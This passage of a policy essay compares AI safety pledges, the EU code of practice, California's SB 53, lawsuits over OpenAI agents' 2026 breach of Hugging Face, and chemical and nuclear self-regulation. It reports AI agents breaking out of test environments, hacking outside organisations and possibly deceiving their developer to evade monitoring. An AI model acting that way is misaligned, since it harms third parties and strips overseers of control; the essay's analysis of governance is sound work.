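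The Commission lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. Meta, Nvidia, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu are not on the list.

The safety chapter matters only to the few companies with the most advanced models, so the number of signatories overstates its reach. But it can matter a lot to those companies. For example, Mistral never published the framework it promised at Seoul, but under the code it would need one for any model that the chapter covers.

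Like any company that hasn't signed the code, Meta must still meet the AI Act's requirements and find its own way to prove that it does. The Commission tells signatories to expect less paperwork and more legal certainty, but the code states that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. A signatory could therefore follow every measure and still lose a case under the Act.

### What a signatory must do

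CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the safety chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out a process that runs roughly as follows for a company with a new model:

1. The company writes a safety framework and approves it at least two weeks before release. The EU's AI Office receives an unredacted copy within five business days of approval.
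2. It assesses four risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people.
3. It brings in outside evaluators who don't depend on it financially. The code suggests that most tests need at least 20 business days.
4. It compares the results with risk levels it has defined in advance, allows a safety margin, and goes ahead only if the risks are acceptable.
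5. It normally sends the AI Office a report by the release date, explaining its decision and including at least five random samples from each relevant test.

The fourth step resembles the Seoul promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks exceed the company's thresholds. The company still chooses the levels and decides whether the risk is acceptable. But for the four listed risks, the levels must be measurable, and at least one must be above what the model can already do. The company must also justify its choice to a regulator.

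In the earlier example, three invented companies had models that helped biology graduates complete a dangerous procedure. Under the code, Company B could still set its threshold at the point where most graduates succeed. But it would have to write the threshold down, explain why a lower success rate was acceptable, and add a margin in case its tests had understated the model's ability.

The code is much more exact about protecting model weights than the 2023 White House text, in which companies promised an "appropriately secure environment". Signatories of the code must name the attackers they plan to withstand, including criminals outside any government. The glossary defines a group of such criminals as roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. The listed protections include strong encryption and a check, at least every six months,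 of who has access to the weights.

Reports of serious incidents also have deadlines. A company has two days to report that its model contributed to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The period starts when the company learns of its model's involvement, so poor monitoring can still delay a report.

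The chapter uses the word "appropriate" throughout, and the glossary defines it as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose". That gives a regulator a basis for argument but leaves plenty of room for disagreement. The commitments also have exceptions. A company that searches early for qualified evaluators and finds none can go ahead without them, as long as it takes the extra uncertainty into account. The security commitment doesn't apply to a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. This makes sense because a thief would gain little, but it also means that a company can end its rivals' duty to protect weaker models by publishing a powerful one.

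### The Commission's powers and its first cases

The AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. The Commission can investigate suspected violations and fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A developer with yearly sales of $50 billion could owe up to $1.5 billion. The Next Web reported in August that the Commission can also evaluate models itself and restrict their access to the European market.

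The AI Office's first cases concern the incidents of summer 2026 in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models hacked outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating both companies. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), they had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the office considered these insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models. On security, the office asked whether companies run models in environments the models cannot break out of.

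On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could open that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had requested information from the two companies and was assessing their replies. As of 6 December, then, the Commission had not formally accused either company of breaking the law.

The AI Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during testing, so some lawyers doubt that the Act covers them. Stanciuc reports, though, that according to people familiar with the matter, the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The code is clearer than the Act, because its signatories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, promise to assess risks over a model's whole life, including development before release. They may therefore have promised more than the Act requires. But the fines are for breaking the Act,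 so a company could argue that it can't be fined for breaking the extra promise.

Timing could also cause trouble. The attack on Hugging Face took place in July, a few weeks before the Commission gained its enforcement powers.

### What SB 53 requires

California legislators first passed SB 1047, a stronger and broader bill on frontier models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024 and convened a group of experts to propose another approach. SB 53 follows their report. A California Assembly analysis described SB 53 as taking "a very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. It became law in September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025).

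The California Legislature's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) places its main duties on a "large frontier developer". This is a company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Such a company must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework.

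The framework must cover ten topics, including thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, protection of unreleased weights and the risks of using models internally. The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days of making it.

The law focuses on catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The risk counts only if the model would contribute by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control. These thresholds are much more precise than "severe risks" in the Seoul text, but they exclude a great deal of harm.

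| Question | EU safety chapter | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act? | Signatories with the most advanced models; the AI Act also binds companies that didn't sign | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue |
| What must they do? | Assess risks against measurable levels and go ahead only if they are acceptable | Publish a framework on ten topics and follow it |
| What triggers it? | Developing, using or releasing a covered model | Meeting the computing and revenue thresholds |
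| By when? | Framework two weeks before release; incident reports in 2 to 15 days | Changes published in 30 days; incident reports in 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Who checks? | The AI Office | State officials, mainly the Attorney General |
| What follows a breach? | If it breaks the AI Act, up to 3% of yearly sales | Up to $1 million per violation |

Only California's Attorney General can sue for SB 53's penalties. The maximum for one violation is $1 million, which is 0.002% of a year's sales for a developer with sales of $50 billion. The law also forbids a developer to punish employees who work on these risks for reporting a breach, so they can help the state discover one. Those employees can sue over retaliation, but customers can't use SB 53 to enforce a framework.

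SB 53 defines reportable incidents narrowly. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring counts even if nobody is hurt, but only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI's duty to report such an incident under SB 53 would probably depend on what the agents did to deceive OpenAI. The EU code's five-day rule for serious cybersecurity breaches would probably cover the same attack.

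Incident reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services and stay out of public records. The office will publish anonymised summaries starting in 2027. Outsiders can read the framework, but they might not learn which company reported an incident.

### Three lawsuits and what they rely on

California's case against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026, rests mainly on laws older than SB 53. The title page of the Attorney General's complaint cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its rules on public nuisance, but not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A public nuisance interferes with rights that a community shares.

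The deception claim concerns OpenAI's assurances that it controlled and supervised its experiments. The complaint alleges that the company deliberately removed safeguards while testing models, and that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 losses of control but had publicly disclosed only 27. The state had announced its investigation in September and served a subpoena on September 30. Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling.

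The nuisance claim doesn't depend on any promise. *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's unsafe experiments.

OpenAI's spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit singled the company out for a challenge that every major lab has identified. He added that OpenAI had since published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with the state (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The comparison with other labs may help against the nuisance claim if OpenAI can show that it took as much care as they did. It is a poor answer to the deception claim, since other labs' problems don't make OpenAI's own statements true.

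The state is seeking court orders, the return of improperly obtained money, and $2,500 from each defendant for every violation of the Unfair Competition Law. The total depends on how the court counts violations. If it treated each of a million misled customers as a separate violation, each defendant could owe $2.5 billion. Penalties under this old consumer law could then far exceed those under California's frontier AI statute.

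In an earlier suit, dated 29 September, the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology alleges that OpenAI broke California's computer crime law when its agents accessed Hugging Face's systems and took data without permission. The group also cites a law that took effect in January, under which a developer cannot defend itself by arguing that its AI "autonomously caused the harm" (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents," the group argued (Lotz, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, 2026). It wants a court order to stop the agents from hacking again (Constantin, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, 2026). OpenAI calls the case completely without merit.

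The class action that consumers filed on 18 September relies on antitrust law and accuses four developers of agreeing to slow down.

| Suit | Main legal ground | Role of the company's own words |
|---|---|---|
| California against OpenAI | Unfair competition and public nuisance | The basis of the deception claim |
| Non-profit against OpenAI | Computer crime law | Little or none |
| Consumers against four developers | Antitrust law | Evidence of an illegal agreement |

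All three cases appear to be at an early stage. Two already use companies' public statements against them. One alleges that OpenAI failed to live up to its assurances, and the other alleges that companies agreed to be careful together. Either case could lead a cautious lawyer to advise a company to say less. The computer crime case gives lawyers no such reason, because vaguer promises wouldn't change whether OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

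### Why an exact promise costs more

SB 53 makes a developer liable for failing "to comply with its own frontier AI framework". Suppose developer A promises 30 days of outside testing before every release, and developer B promises "appropriate" testing. A manages only 25 days because its evaluators start late, and B spends three. Only A has clearly broken its framework, even though it tested for much longer.

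The expected cost of each promise shows the incentive. In this hypothetical example, each company has a 10% chance of falling short in a given year and faces the maximum penalty of $1 million if the state proves it. The assumed chance of proof is 80% with A's wording, which makes proof easy, and 5% with B's.

- A's expected cost is 0.10 × 0.80 × $1 million = $80,000 a year.
- B's expected cost is 0.10 × 0.05 × $1 million = $5,000 a year.

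These numbers are invented, but whatever the real ones are, A pays more for having written clearly as long as exact wording makes a breach easier to prove.

Under SB 53's good-faith defence, A would not be liable for falsely stating that it had complied if the statement was honest and reasonable. The defence doesn't cover the failure to comply itself, although the court would consider how severe the failure was when setting the penalty.

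An extra $75,000 a year is trivial for a company this size, so SB 53's fines alone would give it little reason for concern. A clear breach of a published promise could also support a consumer-protection claim, a shareholder suit or an investigation in Europe, which could be far more expensive.

Legal liability can also be a reason to make exact promises, because accepting it shows customers that a company expects to keep them. Less careful rivals would take on more legal risk by copying those promises. Anthropic or OpenAI might consider the liability worth accepting when selling to a bank or a government. But this works only if buyers compare frameworks closely enough to notice the difference.

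### What the rewritten frameworks show

If liability were making frameworks vaguer, we would expect exact promises to disappear faster once SB 53 applied. The clearest example that fits this prediction came on 24 February 2026, less than eight weeks after the law took effect, when version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy dropped the promise to pause unilaterally.

The timing suggests that the new law prompted Anthropic's change, but this is weak evidence. Anthropic gave other reasons and did not blame the law. Other companies had loosened their frameworks earlier. OpenAI's competitor clause dates from April 2025, five months before SB 53 became law, and Google DeepMind removed the number from its threshold for faster AI research in 2025. These companies could have been preparing for laws they saw coming, but rivalry and the difficulty of measuring risks would explain the changes just as well.

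Zhu's count of weakened commitments doesn't settle the matter either, because it combines revisions from before and after SB 53 took effect. A better test would compare exact commitments at companies above and below the $500 million revenue threshold, before and after 1 January 2026. If the law caused the change, the larger companies should have removed more of these commitments from that date. But only about a dozen frameworks have been published, so one company's rewrite could decide the result.

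The duty to explain changes gives California an easier case to investigate. Before SB 53, a company that revised its framework without explanation, as xAI did, broke only a Seoul promise that nobody enforced. A large developer that made a material change in 2026 without publishing a justification would have broken state law.

### How minimum content rules could help

A minimum content rule sets out what a framework must contain, so a company can't avoid liability by leaving the difficult parts vague. SB 53 has only a weak version. A developer must describe how it "approaches" each of the ten topics, and a paragraph promising appropriate thresholds and suitable outside assessments might be enough. The EU code goes further and requires measurable risk levels for the four listed risks. A framework with no measurable level for cyberattacks would fall short of the code, whatever the company did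 in practice.

If the law required every framework to state a minimum period of outside testing, B's promise of "appropriate" testing would break the rule as soon as B published it. Assuming the same penalty and an 80% chance that the state acts, B's expected cost would rise from $5,000 to $800,000. A's would stay at $80,000, making its exact promise cheaper than B's vague one.

B could respond by promising just one day of testing, which would be exact and easy to keep but almost useless. A content rule therefore also needs a minimum, such as the 20 business days that the EU code describes as suitable for most tests. The minimum would also protect A from being undercut by a rival that promised less. But a fixed number can become outdated, and a company may treat it as a target and promise nothing more.

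The EU code partly addresses this by requiring methods that are "at least state-of-the-art", so the standard rises as testing improves. This brings back some of the vagueness, because a company and the AI Office may disagree about what the state of the art is, though the office can at least base its case on the unredacted framework and test results.

Confidentiality also reduces the legal risk of being precise. Under the EU code, a company can give the AI Office exact thresholds and publish only a summary, which gives private plaintiffs less to quote. Researchers and rivals then cannot check the exact terms, so much more depends on the regulator's competence and willingness to act. SB 53 requires companies to publish the framework itself, although they may redact trade secrets and security details if they describe what they removed and why.

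California's Department of Technology must recommend any updates to SB 53 by 1 January 2027, but the required review covers only which models and developers the law applies to, not what developers' frameworks must contain.

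## Why the wording stays vague and whether it replaces safety work

Of the seven cases since 2023, only the European and Californian rules carry penalties for violations. The table uses Anthropic's June 2026 offer to represent the proposals to slow down.

| Case | Who must act? | What must they do? | What triggers it? | By when? | Who checks? | What follows a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
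| White House commitments, 2023 | Each signatory | Mostly "develop" or "work toward" | For testing, major releases of models beyond the frontier | No date | Nobody named | Nothing |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Each signatory | Publish a framework and stay below its own thresholds | Thresholds the company chooses | Framework by the Paris summit | Nobody named | Nothing |
| Threat-sharing agreement, 2025 | Members that receive information | Use it only for nine purposes | Receiving it | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
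| Offer to pause, June 2026 | Anthropic, alongside rivals | Slow down or pause | A verified stop by rivals | No date | A system nobody has built | Nothing |
| Standards Authority, planned | Undecided | Follow standards not yet written | Benchmarks not yet chosen | No date for compliance | Certified auditors, perhaps the Authority | Not set out |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Each signatory | Set up four layers of control | Training and deploying frontier models | First steps by 31 December 2026 | An auditor the company hires, and its board | Nothing |
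| EU code and California's SB 53 | Code signatories; large developers | Assess risks against measurable levels; publish and follow a framework | Working on a covered model; passing size thresholds | Deadlines in days | The AI Office; state officials | Fines |

The table omits the tests that OpenAI and Anthropic ran on each other's models in 2025 because they were finished and created no ongoing duty. Those tests were also more specific than most of the promises in the table.

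The voluntary texts are clearest about who must act and weakest on what happens after a breach. They include dates mainly where a government supplied them, as with Seoul and the December 2026 meeting on the accord. The biggest change since 2023 is that the accord requires someone outside the company to do the checking, although the company can choose a checker that suits it.

### Every signatory can block a term

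A joint text needs every signatory's consent, so a company can remove a term by refusing to sign. Suppose five developers would accept 30, 20, 20, 10 and 0 days of outside testing before each release. If all five have to sign, the text cannot require any minimum number of days, and the developers can write "appropriate testing" to avoid stating that openly. The organiser could get ten days by leaving out the least willing company, or twenty by leaving out the two least willing.

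Agreement also gets harder as the group grows. If each company had an independent 90% chance of accepting an exact term, the chance that all of them would accept it would be 81% for two companies, 53% for six and only 19% for sixteen. Real companies watch each other and get similar legal advice, so their decisions aren't independent and the true drop is probably smaller.

The Seoul commitments fit this explanation well. Sixteen companies from several continents signed a text that let each choose its own thresholds, whereas two companies agreed on particular models and tests in 2025.

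The safety frameworks don't fit the explanation that wording stays vague because rivals must agree on it. Each company writes its own framework without needing a rival's approval, yet reviewers found all of them weak on how much risk the company would accept. Anthropic's June offer to pause, which it also wrote alone, contained no date.

The EU avoided giving companies a veto by having independent experts write its code of practice. Companies could comment on the drafts, but Meta's refusal to sign didn't weaken the text for anyone else, and the other chapters stayed in place when xAI signed only the safety chapter.

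### Nobody has agreed how to measure the risks

Companies can't promise to stay below a common level of danger if nobody knows how to measure it. Tech Monitor reported at the time of the Seoul summit that the signatories had not agreed on a common and precise definition of their thresholds. Governments had not settled on shared thresholds either. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 nations ended the same summit by agreeing to develop them, including for when a model's capabilities could pose severe risks without safeguards. It is therefore hard to blame the companies for leaving out a specific number.

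The lack of a science of AI risk does little to explain why the September 2026 accord is vague. Its worst gaps are about who counts as an independent auditor, who chooses the auditor and when the auditor has to report. Other industries settled such questions long ago, and answering them doesn't require a science of AI risk.

Measurement problems can explain vague answers to two of the six questions, what companies must do and what triggers the duty, but not why a text has no date, no penalty and nobody assigned to check compliance. Even for the trigger, California legislators used computing operations and revenue as a rough substitute. That will miss some dangerous models and catch some harmless ones, but a company can tell whether the law covers it. The voluntary texts could also have used a rough measure and set a date for replacing it.

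### Exact terms could give away secrets

A public list of the safeguards around a model's weights would help a thief plan the theft. A detailed list of biological tests could show an attacker what to ask and a rival what the company was working on. These risks may be why the 2023 promise to keep weights in an "appropriately secure environment" is vague. They also help explain why the threat-sharing agreement is unpublished, since the Frontier Model Forum has said the exchanges cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and advanced cyber threats.

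But the EU code is public and sets much more exact duties on the same sensitive subject. Only the AI Office has to see the details of how a company meets them.

A company usually needs to keep the evidence secret, but it can do that without making the promise vague. A thief would learn almost nothing from the promise "An outside inspector will compare our access list with our staff list twice a year." Thresholds for biological risk are harder to publish safely, because the threshold may describe a dangerous skill.

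### Governments want signatures

A summit lasts a day or two, and the host government needs something to announce at the end. Anyone can count signatures immediately, but it can take months to find out whether the promises were any good.

Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* reported the sixteen signatures on the Seoul commitments as a "historic first" and added that the risk thresholds would be decided in France. A law firm's summary, Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, stated more clearly that each company would set its own. The British government's web page for the commitments lists one update since publication, made three days before the Paris summit to add more signatories. Two of the companies that joined late, MiniMax and 01.ai, have published no safety framework.

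The White House also collected signatures from eight more companies in September 2023, and The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord* pointed out that they would face no punishment for failing to follow through. One of the 2026 accord's two pages is for signatures. Basu described that accord as making self-regulation Washington's formal response to the most alarming series of AI safety failures so far, and thought President Trump presented it as proof that a divided industry could still govern itself. A ceremony with six executives supports that message whatever the text requires.

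However, governments can get exact terms when they have a use for them. The Commerce Department's May 2026 deal with Microsoft, Google and xAI specified who would test new models and when, because the department wanted the models for its own security tests. The accord is also a partial exception to the vagueness, because the administration that hosted the ceremony added deadlines two months later.

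### How much these explanations cover

The wording also stays vague for three other reasons. A specific agreement to pause together could violate antitrust law, breaking a specific promise exposes a company to greater liability, and clauses that depend on what competitors do protect a careful company from careless rivals.

The companies' vetoes and the governments' wish for signatures seem to be the main reasons the public pledges are vague, because they reinforce each other. A company's refusal matters only because the host wants its name on the list. A host that cared more about content could drop the least willing company and publish a stricter text with fewer signatures. These judgements rest on the finished texts, because there is little public record of who objected to which words, apart from the EU's published drafts.

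The lack of penalties is the hardest gap to excuse. Antitrust law partly explains it, since it often restricts how far competitors can punish each other for breaking a collective agreement. But each company could set a penalty for itself, for example by promising business customers a refund if it released a model without the tests it had announced. None of the voluntary texts in the table includes such a penalty.

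### Visible structures in place of substance

Critics of the pledges have a more serious complaint than vagueness. They suspect that companies respond to demands for safety with documents, committees and audits that look like safety work, and that everyone then treats these as the real thing.

The sociologist Lauren Edelman described a similar process in employment law in 1992. The US Civil Rights Act made it illegal for employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, but it didn't clearly define discrimination. *Organizations and Law*, from the podcast Talking About Organizations, explains that employers therefore had to work out for themselves what the term meant and how to measure their compliance. The law also dealt more with procedures than with results, and enforcement was weak.

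Edelman used a survey of 346 organisations to study how they had responded. Many had created anti-discrimination offices and written rules. According to Talking About Organizations, some responses succeeded in showing effort, so they became accepted and other organisations then copied them. A later grant abstract on the website Grantome described such structures as "symbols of attention to law". According to the abstract, research had shown little about whether they made employees more likely to assert their rights.

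The theory doesn't require anyone to be cynical. An office that a company sets up for appearances may hire people who take the job seriously and end up helping employees. But outsiders may note that the office exists and stop asking whether the company discriminates. In a 1999 article on grievance procedures, Edelman and colleagues argued that courts can come to accept structures that employers invented as evidence that those employers obeyed the law, which lets regulated organisations help decide what the law means.

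AI developers have even more freedom than those employers, because most of their promises aren't backed by law. Their safety frameworks share many elements, and the accord's four layers consist almost entirely of structures. If the Standards Authority writes its founders' existing practices into its standards, and regulators later accept its certificate, the companies will have defined compliance much as the employers did.

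The evidence is mixed on whether the structures change what happens inside a company. The New York Times report on dismissed warnings at OpenAI suggests that safety staff can be powerless, but the thresholds in OpenAI's framework did affect what it disclosed about its models. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) asked whether Anthropic's plan to admit independent evaluators would produce meaningful oversight, but nobody can yet answer that from results.

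Some critics already reject self-regulation. In May 2026, after reports that the White House was considering a group to oversee testing before release, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute called the idea a recognition that "Big Tech cannot self-regulate" (Hardin (2026), in *White House working group on AI*). Less than five months later, the president praised the companies for policing themselves.

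### What happened in the chemical industry

The American chemical industry provides a better test, because the government was already measuring how much pollution its factories released. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. Favourable public opinion of chemical companies fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The industry's main trade association launched the Responsible Care programme in October 1989 to improve both safety and public opinion.

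Every member of the association had to adopt ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. King and Lenox noted in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that the codes set standards for companies' inputs but not their outputs. One code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but didn't specify an amount, so a company could comply by redesigning its production process or by using less paper in its offices.

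Companies assessed their own progress each year and their chief executives signed the results, but no outsider had to verify them. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could revoke a company's membership but had never done so for failing to follow the codes.

King and Lenox compared members with non-members from 1987 to 1996, using emissions that factories had to report to the government. Their data covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies. Between 130 and 160 of the companies were members, and they owned about a third of the facilities. The method worked in three steps:

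1. **Weight the chemicals.** The researchers gave more weight to more poisonous substances, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol.
2. **Compare like with like.** For each year and each branch of the industry, they estimated how much a facility of a given size would normally release. A facility's score was the difference between its actual and expected releases.
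3. **Track the change.** They combined the scores for each company and measured how much it improved from one year to the next.

Companies that were dirtier than others in their branch of the industry were more likely to be members of the programme. In the main analysis, members then improved more slowly than non-members. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, and its rate of improvement rose after the programme began. But members improved no faster than they had before, so the faster improvement came from companies that hadn't joined.

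The study is much stronger evidence that the programme failed to help than that it did harm. When King and Lenox compared each company with its own earlier record, the difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. But that comparison depended on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. Members might also have reported their emissions more carefully than others, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. Emissions were also only one part of the programme, which covered accidents, transport and relations with neighbours as well.

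King and Lenox suggested that a programme like this could do harm by giving poor performers some protection from criticism, because outsiders find it harder to tell careful companies from the rest when they all carry the same badge. Alternatively, the programme may have drawn attention to the companies without a badge and pushed them to improve.

*Policing Pollution* (Cunningham, 1994), a report for Australia's Criminology Research Council, also identified collective action problems in Responsible Care and argued for a different approach to regulating the industry. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) drew on several studies of the programme and identified three recurring problems: bad performers may join for cover (adverse selection), members may do less once they have joined (moral hazard), and companies may benefit from a better reputation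 built by others' efforts (free riding).

AI developers don't show all three in the same way. The first seven companies to sign at the White House scored better on public evidence than those that joined later, and DeepSeek, which has no framework, never signed at Seoul. So there is little sign that the worst performers were eager to join. Moral hazard looks more plausible, since several companies signed at Seoul, got the credit and never published the frameworks they had promised.

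The chemical programme did become stricter. When Lenox presented follow-up research in 2002, an industry representative replied that a modern management system had replaced the old codes. The association had also added a compulsory security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King cited a federal report that credited their research with a direct role in improving the programme. King has an interest in that conclusion, but the order of events supports it, since the industry tightened the programme after outsiders used public data to show that it wasn't working.

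### How nuclear operators inspect each other

After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, American nuclear companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every company licensed to operate or build a commercial nuclear plant in the country belongs to it. INPO described its work in a chapter of the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, which the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), published in May 2026.

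Teams that include staff from other companies visit each plant about every two years. They compare its performance with standards in 15 areas and give it an overall numerical grade. INPO also watches performance data between visits and sends help when a plant starts to decline. INPO has about 375 staff, including people on loan from its members, and expected to borrow another 650 for short assignments in 2025.

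A bad grade has several consequences:

- **Peer pressure.** Chief executives have to attend a meeting about the evaluations, and those with poorly performing plants must explain themselves to the others, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). "When the CEO of INPO calls you, you call him back immediately," one executive said.
- **Insurance.** The industry's collective insurer receives the evaluation reports, and the results affect what members pay.
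- **Escalation.** If a company doesn't respond, INPO can take the problem to its chief executive, then to its board, and can finally suspend its membership.
- **The regulator.** If INPO learns that a plant has broken federal rules and the owner hasn't reported it, INPO has to make sure that the NRC finds out.

King and Lenox reported that INPO had twice shown its own assessment to the NRC, which ordered a shutdown in one case. INPO can't order a shutdown itself. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1991), a review by Congress's audit office, found that INPO had no legal authority over the companies and that they had not created it to replace the regulator.

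As calculated earlier, how well a penalty deters cheating depends on its size multiplied by the chance that the cheating is proven. Under Responsible Care, there was almost no chance of proving cheating, because members graded themselves, and there was almost no penalty. INPO's visits raise the chance that someone finds a problem, and the insurer and the regulator make it expensive to leave it unfixed.

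The main study of INPO, Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, credits self-regulation with a surprising success. INPO reports that accident rates and workers' radiation doses are near record lows, although emergency shutdowns rose in late 2023 and early 2024. It is hard to know how much of the long-term improvement INPO caused, because government regulation continued throughout and every plant belongs to INPO, so nobody can compare members with non-members as King and Lenox did for the chemical industry.

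INPO has also been less open than the chemical industry became through its data. It keeps its evaluations confidential because it thinks plant staff wouldn't speak frankly otherwise. The campaign group Public Citizen compared 56 INPO reports with reports on the same plants by the regulator, the NRC. According to Energy Daily's *Public citizen slams NRC on nuclear inspections*, the group concluded that the NRC had failed to address issues INPO raised in all eight areas the group examined. If that was right, the industry's inspectors found problems that the NRC could have forced plants to repair but didn't deal with. Public Citizen wasn't a neutral reviewer, since it wanted tougher regulation of nuclear power.

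AI developers would find INPO's model difficult to copy. Rees noted that regulation had reduced the economic competition between INPO's members. An AI developer that delays a release might lose customers to a faster rival, which doesn't usually happen to a nuclear plant that closes for repairs. INPO is also better funded. Its budget of about $110 million comes mostly from the dues of its 22 members and amounts to about $5 million per member. The Frontier Model Forum's revenue of $3 million in 2025 amounts to about $500,000 per member, although its members are much richer companies.

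The oil industry considered the same model after the Deepwater Horizon spill in 2010. A co-chairman of the presidential commission on the spill told Claims Journal that any such body would supplement strong federal regulation. The September 2026 accord has inspectors but no regulator to back them, and the Standards Authority's reported plan has the same weakness.

### The case for loose wording

INPO is also the best example for defenders of loose wording. In its standards, it asks plants for "excellence" and a healthy safety culture, terms no more precise than "appropriate". But experienced inspectors interpret these terms, compare plants and return two years later. Exact wording matters much more without inspections, because outsiders then have only the text to go by.

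Defenders can also argue that loose terms still apply as the technology changes. A 2023 promise to ask every chatbot a particular set of questions would have been easy to check, but it wouldn't have caught the agents that broke out of OpenAI's test environment in 2026. A promise to test for serious dangers covers both chatbots and agents.

Someone has to adapt the commitments, though. King listed forums for negotiating new rules as a feature of more effective programmes. INPO issues new standards when it sees a bad trend, as it did after a rise in engineering failures in 2014. The 2023 White House text had no procedure for revision. The 2026 accord is better because it includes a promise of regular meetings on standards, but no company has to follow the result.

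Loose terms can also bring in reluctant companies. If the Seoul text had required measurable thresholds at once, it might have attracted only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which already had thresholds and needed the commitment least. Instead, seven other signatories later published frameworks. Even a weak framework gives outsiders something to criticise and a starting point for improvement. But the loose terms also allowed Mistral and others to sign and never publish a framework.

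Finally, voluntary commitments can become law. California passed its law requiring published frameworks about sixteen months after Seoul, when several of the companies it covers already had one, which probably made the law easier to accept. But the pledges were not the only source of AI legislation. The EU had largely settled its AI Act before the summit, and California's legislators had their own earlier bill. The accord could also become law, since Open Magazine reported that Washington was considering giving it legal force, but the president's opposition to federal AI legislation makes this unlikely soon.

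All three arguments are weaker given how long voluntary commitments can take to strengthen. The chemical industry's Responsible Care initiative took about thirteen years to get from self-assessment to outside verification of its security programme. A delay that long is a bigger problem for AI developers, which release new frontier models several times a year.

### How to tell flexibility from evasion

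Loose wording that helps a company learn should leave different traces from loose wording that helps it avoid blame.

| What to observe | Useful flexibility | Evasion |
|---|---|---|
| Terms that need no new science, such as the auditor's name and reporting date | Exact from the start | As vague as everything else |
| Revisions to a framework | Terms become more exact as tests improve | Exact terms become vague |
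| An alarming test result | The company delays a release or adds a safeguard | The company reinterprets the promise and carries on |
| Two outside reviewers with the same access | They usually reach the same verdict | They can't agree, or nobody gets access |
| A proposed law with the same terms | Signatories support it | Signatories oppose it |
| Safety record after signing | Improves more than that of similar non-signatories | Doesn't improve any faster |

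In Zhu's count of revisions, the weakened commitments look more like evasion, but companies also added new commitments, and some old ones may have been worth dropping. A fairer test would be whether a company replaces a measure it drops with a better one. Google DeepMind didn't do this when it removed the number from its threshold for faster AI research.

The accord's deadline for hiring auditors will soon provide evidence of whether companies will be specific about the terms that are easy to specify. A company can name its auditor and publish what the auditor will examine without revealing secrets or needing a breakthrough in measurement. If it announces only that it has hired an auditor, the vagueness would be hard to defend by citing secrecy or the difficulty of measurement.

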